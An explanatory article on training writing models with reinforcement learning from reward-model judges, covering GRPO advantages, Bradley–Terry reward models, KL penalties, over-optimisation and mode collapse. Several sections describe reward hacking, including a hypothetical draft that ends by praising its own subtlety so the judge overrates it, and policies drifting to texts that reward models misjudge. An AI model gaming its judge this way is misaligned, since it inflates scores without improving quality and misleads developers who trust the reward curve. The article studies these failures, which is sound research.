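# Reinforcement learning from reward models for open-ended writing without reference answers

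## How a writing model is trained when there is no reference answer

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a numerical score, called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models usually go through this after they have learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

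A short story has no correct version to compare a draft with, so the reward can't come from an answer key, as it can for arithmetic. Developers instead use a second model, called a judge, to evaluate each draft, and its evaluation serves as the reward. A judge trained on people's preferences between texts is a reward model.

The obvious alternative to learning from preferences is imitation, and most developers start there, fine-tuning the model on examples of good texts. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this teaches the model to reproduce what good answers look like without defining what the user wanted. Its example is humour, which nobody knows how to write as a formula for a computer to maximise. Learning from preferences instead assumes that the user's aim can be represented by a function that assigns a number to each text, and that a neural network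 can approximate this function. The first assumption is a bold one for fiction, since it puts a farce and an elegy written for the same prompt on a single scale.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using people's choices between stretches of play. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019 and to summarisation in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three steps that ChatGPT then made famous: imitating good answers, training a reward model on human comparisons, and optimising against that model. Late in 2024 the open Tülu 3 project introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on problems whose answers a program can check, and DeepSeek-R1 popularised the approach the following year. In 2025 several groups used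 reinforcement learning specifically to improve writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, name LongWriter-Zero, Writing-Zero and EvolvR, all of which used language models as judges.

### One training step

In a training step, the policy generates several drafts for a prompt such as "Write a story in which a piano tuner finds something inside the piano." Because sampling involves chance, the tuner might find a love letter in one draft and a nest of mice in another. A judge scores the drafts, and the training algorithm calculates each draft's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the group's average. If four drafts score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the advantage is negative for the 6, zero for the two 7s and positive for the 8. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that the token choices in the 8 become somewhat more probable and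 those in the 6 somewhat less. The 7s contribute nothing to this change. The algorithm then discards the drafts and moves on to the next prompts.

A real training step does this for many prompts at once, and a run takes hundreds of steps or more. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for about 800 steps on 13,000 prompts, 5,000 of them from a writing dataset.

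The judge scores only the finished story, so each draft gets one reward, however long it is. Chaudhari and colleagues treat each token as an action, picked by the policy from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, and the text so far as the state. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such runs, gives every token in a draft the same advantage. So if the story that scored 6 had a superb first paragraph and a flat ending, the update makes both less likely. Training separates the two only over many groups, in which good openings appear more often in good drafts.

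The step is the same for a mathematics problem except for how the answer is scored. The dataset holds the correct answer, and a short program compares it with the policy's final line and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so a wrong number fails however the solution is worded. A story's score comes from a model that makes errors, and it measures a quality that varies by degree and on which readers disagree. A practical obstacle, noted in *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is that datasets for open writing usually have no reference answers, or only poor ones.

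### Scoring a draft by its closeness to a human text

When a prompt has no reference answer, developers can use a human-written text as a substitute and reward drafts that resemble it. ROUGE, an old measure from summarisation research, counts the word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore compares a neural network's internal representations of their words, so synonyms also raise the score.

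Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tried ROUGE and BERTScore as GRPO rewards. Their prompts asked for explanations and other everyday texts of about 185 words, and GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 3.59 before this training. Its average fell to 3.37 after training on ROUGE and to 3.49 after training on BERTScore.

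The researchers' own scorer, PrefBERT, also receives the human text, but they trained it on about 19,000 examples to predict the quality rating a draft had received alongside that text. The policy trained on PrefBERT's scores reached 3.98, and one trained with a reward model that had no access to a human text reached 3.99. Human raters found the second policy's answers long-winded, and GPT-4 may have given them higher scores for their length.

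The gap looks even wider on news summaries, where Ou and colleagues report a 99% win rate for their method over ROUGE training, as judged by GPT-4o. However, the ROUGE-trained summaries were only about a fifth as long, which may explain part of the difference.

If the human-written story for the piano prompt is about a hidden letter, a better story about mice would score badly because it doesn't have the same words or plot.

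Wang and colleagues use a different method to stay near human text, without a judge during training. They fine-tune a model on good writing and then reward each token by its log-probability under that model. On its own, this reward favours the blandest choice at every point because the most probable token always scores highest, a problem they call triviality bias. To correct it, they add a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning made more probable, and shrink the bonus for tokens that were nearly certain anyway. They also add the dataset's own text to each group of drafts, which raises the average that the policy's drafts have to beat. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 on the literature and arts part of WritingBench after fine-tuning, 64.6 with the plain reward and 67.8 with the corrected one.

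### Three things that papers call "reference"

The word "reference" can be confusing in this literature. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for the dataset's text, the model before fine-tuning and the model in their KL term.

A reference answer is a text known to be correct or ideal for a prompt. Training "without reference answers" means the judge gets no such text to compare a draft with.

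The starting model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Papers usually call it the reference model, or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is used only to measure how far training has moved the policy, not to provide reference answers.

A comparison draft is another output, often from the policy itself, that a pairwise judge compares with the draft it is scoring. It may be no better than that draft. A method can work without reference answers and still have a "reference model" in its objective.

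### Learning a score from pairs

For people and language models alike, picking the better of two texts is an easier and more reliable task than marking one text out of ten. The usual training data for a reward model are therefore pairs: one prompt, a preferred text and a rejected one. Turning pairs into scores takes some assumption about how preferences arise, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a reader prefers $i$ to $j$ at

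$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A text of strength 3 beats a text of strength 1 three times out of four. Now write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here, that probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

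To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that produces one number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and text $y$. Then they look for the weights that make the choices people really made as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For a chosen text $y_c$ and a rejected text $y_r$ it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

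If the model scores both texts equally, it gives the text the human chose a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen text 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores the rejected text 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

Because the formula compares only texts written for the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. A sonnet and a ghost story written for different prompts can therefore both score 8 without being equally good. When two drafts are written for the same prompt, a reader should prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time if the gap is 2 points, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points.

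But a small gap between two scores is ambiguous, and this matters more for stories than for most things. If 60% of readers choose text A over text B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.4 higher. The gap is the same whether the two texts are nearly equal or A is a strange, divisive story that six readers in ten love and the other four can't stand, compared with a safe one.

A scalar reward model takes one draft and returns one number. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its score or choice. A pairwise judge takes two drafts and picks the better one. Ou and colleagues have the policy compare its own drafts this way and use each draft's share of wins as its reward. A rubric judge works through a written list of criteria one by one. In Weng and colleagues' version, a language model marks each criterion yes, part or no (1, 0.5 or 0), and the rubric score is the weighted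 average. To this score they add an overall impression and some checks by code, such as one on length. The categories overlap, since a pairwise judge may also write a critique first.

### From scores to an update

Every one of these judges ends in a number, and the algorithm still has to turn that number into a change of the policy's weights. It can't simply trace the effect of a weight on the score, because random sampling of tokens stands in between. Policy-gradient methods get round this with a small piece of algebra. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ writes draft $y$. The expected reward is

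$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and the gradient of any positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is an average over the policy's own drafts, and four are enough for a rough estimate. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction the weights must move to make draft $y$ more probable, and the reward, which can come from a black-box judge, sets how far they move.

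With raw scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, though, all four drafts get a hefty push upwards, and the useful difference between them drowns in the luck of which drafts came up. The remedy is to subtract a baseline. This doesn't distort the average, because probabilities always sum to 1 and a reward that is the same for every draft therefore has a gradient of zero. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains another large model just to predict the baseline. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, saves that expense by using the mean score of the group. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

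$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The full objective for a group of $G$ drafts, as Lambert gives it, is the mean of $J_1, \dots, J_G$, with one term for each draft. The term for draft $i$ is an average over its tokens:

$$J_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big].$$

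Here $|y_i|$ is the length of draft $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy generated the draft. At the first update the two probabilities are equal, so $\rho$ is 1. Developers commonly make one to four updates on the same drafts, and $\rho$ starts to move away from 1 after the first.

Clipping limits that drift. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the word "mice" in the best draft had an initial probability of 0.10. The updates raise it until it passes 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so the minimum selects it. Because the clipped term doesn't change with the weights, the objective stops raising the word's probability. For a word from the worst draft with the same initial probability, the objective stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08. Clipping still allows corrections. If updates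 on other tokens lower the probability of "mice" to 0.07, the objective raises it again.

All of this applies to changes within one batch. Each new batch starts a fresh comparison, so ten batches that each raised a token's probability by a fifth would multiply it by about six. The KL term at the end of the formula limits the total change.

### What happens when the scores are close together

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely a group's scores are spread. For scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the judge scores another group 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1, the deviations are ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same.

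| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages after division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 6.9, 7, 7, 7.1 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reader would prefer the best draft to the worst 88% of the time in the first group, but only 55% of the time in the second. The policy update is equally large in both cases. If the judge's scores shift up or down by a tenth of a point for irrelevant reasons, such as a character's name or an extra sentence, then the score differences in the second group are only noise, and the division scales them up to a full-sized update.

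*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two drafts per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so 7.00 against 7.01 counts as much as 2 against 9. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on agents, proves a more general result that applies to any prompt with sampled outputs. It shows that the lower bound on the error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. One of the two groups in the table has 100 times less variance than the other, so its lower bound is 100 times higher, other things being equal.

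Dividing by the standard deviation is easier to justify in mathematics. If one attempt in eight solves a problem, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it, and the extra weight goes to a confirmed success on a hard problem. Lambert considers losing that weight a disadvantage of dropping the division. A single high score from a writing judge has no such confirmation. Much of the analysis of GRPO's many variants assumes checkable answers, so it may not apply to writing. For example, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reduces the differences between the three algorithms to how they treat the standard deviation when rewards come from a verifier.

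*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained on open-ended prompts with a scalar reward model and removed the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. Weng and colleagues also removed it, while Ou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues kept it.

The measured harm from the division can be small. On a set of opinion-survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports indistinguishable results with and without the division at two drafts per prompt, and slightly worse results with it at four. Removing the division can also make results worse. *GDPO* (2026) describes models that learned to call software tools under two rewards, one for correctness and one for format. The share of outputs with the right format was 76% with the division and zero without it. A format check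 is much cruder than a literary judgement, but the result is a reason for caution in writing runs that add several rewards together.

### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over texts has moved from the starting model's. One can estimate it by sampling drafts from the policy, dividing each draft's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. Zero means the two models produce the same texts with the same probabilities. A value of 10 means a typical draft has become about 22,000 times more probable, which for a story of 1,000 tokens is an average increase of only about 1% per token.

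The KL penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and it is subtracted from the training objective. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it move further to raise its score. For a given $\beta$, the best policy has an exact formula. Ou and colleagues omit the penalty, arguing that in long runs on reasoning tasks the model moves far from its start anyway.

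The argument for keeping it is that a reward model learns from a finite set of pairs and, as Chaudhari and colleagues warn, can assign wrong values to texts unlike those it saw in training. The policy's early drafts are probably similar enough to those texts. As the policy changes, it produces drafts unlike any the reward model has been tested on, and the updates favour the ones the reward model overrates. Raising the score through a feature that doesn't make the writing better is called reward hacking. The long-winded answers in the PrefBERT experiments of Li and colleagues look like a mild case.

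Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the judge's score keeps rising. A developer watching the reward curve will not notice the decline, because the curve plots only the judge's score.

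## Theory: what a KL penalty does to the trained model

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes text $y$, $\pi(y)$ the policy's probability of writing it, and $r(y)$ the judge's score. Training with a KL penalty maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

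Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without the KL penalty. The best policy then always writes the single highest-scoring text, because giving any probability to another text lowers the average score. They call this distribution collapse. Even a flawless reward model wouldn't prevent it. If one story about the piano tuner really were the best possible, a model that could write only that story would still be no use to anyone who wanted a different one.

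### The best policy for a given β

The penalty changes the answer, and a few lines of algebra give the new one. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums merge:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

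$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Putting this back into the objective leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

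A draft's final probability is therefore its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A score gap of $\Delta$ points between two drafts multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring draft over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities, so it does not matter that Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant arbitrary.

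Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, a belief about what text should look like before anyone has judged it. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, which gets more weight when β is smaller, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. This reading separates two ways a run can fail. The target $\pi^*$ may be a bad distribution because the judge is wrong, or training may not get the policy close to it. A better optimiser helps only with the second problem, and if the target is bad, it makes the result worse by bringing the policy closer to that target.

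### Three drafts and a mistaken judge

Suppose the starting model can write only three drafts for the piano prompt. A is dull, and B is good. C is rare and ends with a paragraph praising its own subtlety, which leads the judge to overrate it. The judge scores the drafts 1, 2 and 4, but their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The formula gives the best policy at each β.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected judge score | Expected true value | KL divergence |
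|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.517 | 0.469 | 0.014 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.134 | 2.02 | 1.48 | 0.94 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.077 | 0.919 | 3.83 | 0.16 | 6.16 |

At first, lowering β mostly moves probability from the dull draft to the good one, and true value peaks at about 1.53, near β = 0.6. Below that, probability shifts to C, and true value collapses while the judge's score climbs faster than before. Each row is the exact best policy for its objective, so this over-optimisation does not come from a failure in the optimisation.

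*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two drafts become equally likely when β equals the gap between their scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. For B and C, that is 2 / log 250, or 0.36. If C were a thousand times rarer, at one draft in a million, this β would fall only to 0.16, because rarity protects against an overrated draft logarithmically.

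A real model can write far more than three stories, so suppose, as a second idealised case, that the scores of the starting model's drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The formula then shifts the whole curve upwards by $s^2/\beta$ without narrowing it, at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain in score therefore equals $s$ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite an observation by Bai and colleagues that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence during training, and they say their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain it. Bell-shaped scores would produce this pattern, at least for policies at their optimum.

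The same calculation shows how quickly the optimum moves away from the starting model's usual drafts as β falls. With $s$ = 1, setting β to 1 raises the average score by one standard deviation. Setting it to 0.1 raises the average by ten, to a score that the starting model would reach about once in $10^{23}$ drafts, and no one has ever checked a judge on texts like those.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

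The sum in the KL term runs over every possible text, so training programs estimate it from the drafts they have. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. Let $q$ be a token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$\text{K1} = -\log q, \qquad \text{K3} = q - 1 - \log q,$$

and adding up either one over the tokens of a draft gives an estimate for the draft. K1 comes straight from the definition. K3 adds $q - 1$, which averages zero over the policy's own samples and cancels much of the noise.

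Suppose that at one point in the story the starting model writes "mice" a quarter of the time and "letters" otherwise, and the policy now writes each half the time. The true KL divergence is 0.144. K1 gives 0.693 for "mice" and −0.405 for "letters", while K3 gives 0.193 for "mice" and 0.095 for "letters". Both estimators average 0.144, but K3, which GRPO uses, is never negative and varies far less from one sample to the next.

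### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of KL divergence can still produce a bad update, because training depends on the gradient of the divergence, not its value. PPO-style training subtracts the estimate from the draft's reward, so drafts that are improbable under the starting model score lower. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly.

KL divergence depends on the policy through both the probability ratio for each text and which texts the policy writes. The second method differentiates the estimate on texts already written, so its gradient captures only the effect on the ratio. For K1, that gradient averages exactly zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but does nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model.

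Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward also produced better models, both on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With K1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β tested. These results hold when the current policy writes the drafts. When an older version wrote them, none of the four ways of applying the penalty gives the correct gradient. Because a program checked the answers, the experiment can test whether training stays stable, but not whether the penalty protects against drafts that a reward model overrates.

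The objective uses reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's texts, while forward KL averages over the starting model's texts. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have ended up estimating forward KL by accident. For a text of one token, the gradient of the K3 estimator in the loss is exactly the gradient of forward KL. For a whole story, the two gradients match at each token, given an opening that the policy wrote.

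GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum under a forward penalty as $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three drafts at β = 1, this gives C a share of 63%, compared with 1.4% under the reverse penalty, and true value falls to 0.50. A forward penalty is large when the policy rarely writes texts that the starting model often writes, but it grows little when the policy starts to favour a text that the starting model almost never writes.

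A simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows the same asymmetry with bell curves. The simulated policy puts 5% of its output in a new cluster six standard deviations from the starting distribution. If the rest of the policy has barely moved, the cluster raises reverse KL from 0.04 to 0.75 but forward KL only from 0.04 to 0.09. If harmless drift has already brought the divergence to 2, the cluster raises reverse KL by 31% and forward KL by 3%. The increases are also proportional to the cluster's share of the output, so a habit that appears in one draft in 200 would be hard to see even in reverse KL.

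GRPO also changes the penalty's strength by dividing the scores, but not the KL term, by the group's standard deviation. This has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. A nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.07 for drafts scoring 6, 7, 7 and 8, and like 0.007 for drafts scoring 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1. So the penalty is weakest when the judge gives the drafts nearly equal scores.

### Gaining score at almost no KL cost

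In the three-draft example, a large enough β keeps C rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a β doesn't always exist. They treat the judge's score as true value plus an error, and the result depends on how often that error is extreme. If the error is light-tailed, larger errors become rarer at least exponentially with size. If it is heavy-tailed, they become rarer more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are uncommon but not astronomically rare.

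Their construction raises the total probability of drafts scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and otherwise leaves the policy as it is. Those drafts add at least $c$ points to the average score, however high the threshold. The resulting KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased.

Suppose $c$ = 10 and the starting model's chance of writing a draft that scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. At $t$ = 1,000, the trained policy writes such a draft 1% of the time, compared with one in a billion for the starting model. The average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. At $t$ = 1,000,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is 0.0003. If the tail is exponential, the same change in the policy produces a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

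Meanwhile, the true value of the writing hardly changes, since nearly all the drafts come from the starting distribution and those with extreme scores got them through errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must find such a policy, since many other policies also score well. They are more worried about runs in which developers adjust β to hold KL divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare hacks more severe, which needs little extra KL.

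Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then expected true value grows without bound as β shrinks. This result doesn't apply to the three drafts, where expected true value fell to 0.16, because the judge's error there is far from independent of true value. It is 0 for A and B and 4 for C, the worst of the three. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence caused the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in 2023 with small reward models.

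Independence between a judge's errors and a text's quality is a strong assumption for literary judging. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but which is exact about very good and very bad texts and noisy about ordinary ones. Selecting hard for its scores yields ordinary texts whose scores are too high by chance, so quality never rises above the ordinary range. It seems quite plausible that a literary judge would behave this way, recognising a masterpiece but scoring competent stories erratically.

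They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat were approximately bell-shaped, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens didn't clearly show whether the tails were heavy. A search for token sequences that Starling overrates found some with high scores, but Llama would almost never write them. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points and result in a KL divergence of 13. These tests measured scores rather than errors, so they only suggest how the errors are distributed.

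A bounded score can't have a heavy tail, and both the weighted rubric of Weng and colleagues and the share of wins that Ou and colleagues use are bounded. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, because in a group of eight no advantage can exceed 2.65, however high the best draft scores. Neither limit would have helped with draft C, because it needed a score of only 4.

### What KL divergence over tokens leaves out

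KL divergence measures how much probabilities change, regardless of whether a reader would notice. If one in five of the starting model's piano stories involves a hidden love letter, a policy that puts a love letter in every story but changes nothing else has a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6. If a story instead involves a thousand choices between two equally likely words, a policy that shifts every choice from 50/50 to 57/43 has a KL divergence of about 10, though few readers would notice the difference. A policy can therefore stay within a modest KL limit while repeating the same plot in every story.

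According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising the probabilities of individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed constraining how often the policy reaches each state instead. The two approaches can differ greatly in robotics or games, where one small action may lead to disaster. The gain for writing looks smaller. A language model's state is the text so far, so its final states are the finished stories, and KL divergence over whole stories already compares how often each model reaches them. Kwa and colleagues add that their heavy-tail result also applies to state frequencies.

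A constraint could also directly target the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, by keeping the policy near the texts the reward model was trained on. Behaviour-supported regularisation, proposed in 2025, takes this approach. It has some appeal because the starting model's distribution only approximates the region where the reward model is reliable. The approximation may be poor if the preference pairs came from another model, or from essays rather than stories.

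### Does the penalised optimum itself collapse?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that, with commonly used settings, the best policy for the penalised objective concentrates on very few outputs, so successful training should reduce variety. Both groups use the same formula for the optimum but differ over the size of β.

If the starting model writes two drafts equally often and they score 7.0 and 7.1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 52.5% of readers prefer the second.

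| β | Odds of the 7.1 draft over the 7.0 draft | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | effectively 100% |

At β = 1, the policy produces the two drafts in the same proportions as readers prefer them. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, it virtually always produces the draft that readers slightly prefer, and the other draft's probability falls to one in $10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, because every text the starting model can write keeps some probability. That probability does stay above zero, but it can be so small that the trained model will practically never produce the text.

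When two drafts have exactly equal scores, the formula keeps the odds between them the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. Training can then never make an unusual story more common relative to a conventional one with the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model favoured. The formula may not fully explain this, because its optimum preserves the starting odds. Unless the starting model almost never answered "2", the training process must have caused some of the shift towards a single answer.

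A model trained to write stories is unlikely to collapse to a single text at moderate settings. Suppose the starting model chooses between two equally likely tokens a thousand times, which makes about $10^{301}$ possible stories. A policy at a KL divergence of 50 could still write $10^{279}$ of them with equal probability. A trained model can lose variety in plot much more easily, even while its sentences keep varying. If a fifth of the starting model's stories have the love letter and the judge scores them 0.6 points higher than the rest, the optimum at β = 0.1 has the love letter in 99% of stories, though only about 65% of readers prefer it.

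Their own test on open-ended prompts showed a mild loss of variety in meaning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on chat prompts, and a measure of this variety fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and variety in wording increased.

Papers from 2026 disagree about the cause of collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising an average score, with the KL penalty only working against it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attribute it to the direction of the divergence. In the identity above, training minimises the reverse divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$, and a policy that can't match this target exactly can keep the divergence low by covering one part of the target well. Minimising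 the forward divergence would force the policy to cover the whole target. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a language model is flexible enough to match the target in either direction, and that changing the direction doesn't widen a narrow target. They also warn that using a forward divergence to penalise distance from the starting model is a different change, and doesn't make the policy cover its target.

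These explanations can be compatible. At β = 0.001, the target distribution is so narrow that the direction of the KL divergence can hardly matter. The target is broad when β = 1, so a policy that still collapses must have failed to match it.

A larger β preserves variety, but how much it hurts performance depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values up to 0.3 on problems with several correct solutions. On a meal-planning task, the largest value kept a diversity measure at 0.93, about the same as the starting model's, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 83% of the time. On a mathematics task, the same β cut that success rate to 21%, while an alternative method that replayed stored correct solutions reached 82%. This replay requires a way to verify solutions, which isn't available for stories.

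Other remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to every draft above a quality threshold. The bonus is larger for drafts that were less likely under the starting model, and it is set so that all drafts above the threshold end up equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the trained model produces outcomes with probabilities proportional to their original rewards.

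Both remedies rely on the judge scoring rare drafts correctly. In the three-draft example, sharing probability in proportion to score gives C 57%. With a threshold of 2, the bonus raises C's share from 1.4% to 32% at β = 1 but lowers it from 92% to 49% at β = 0.25. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment on chat prompts, the bonus did no visible harm. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the resulting policies above those from GRPO.

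### From the optimum to an actual run

All these results describe the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent this policy, $\pi^*$. Many runs also stop long before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that stopping once KL divergence reaches a threshold restrains the policy much as an explicit penalty does, but that the Bayesian result probably doesn't hold for a policy stopped partway. In a run with no KL term, such as that of Ou and colleagues, the optimal policy produces only one text per prompt, and early stopping helps keep training from reaching that point.

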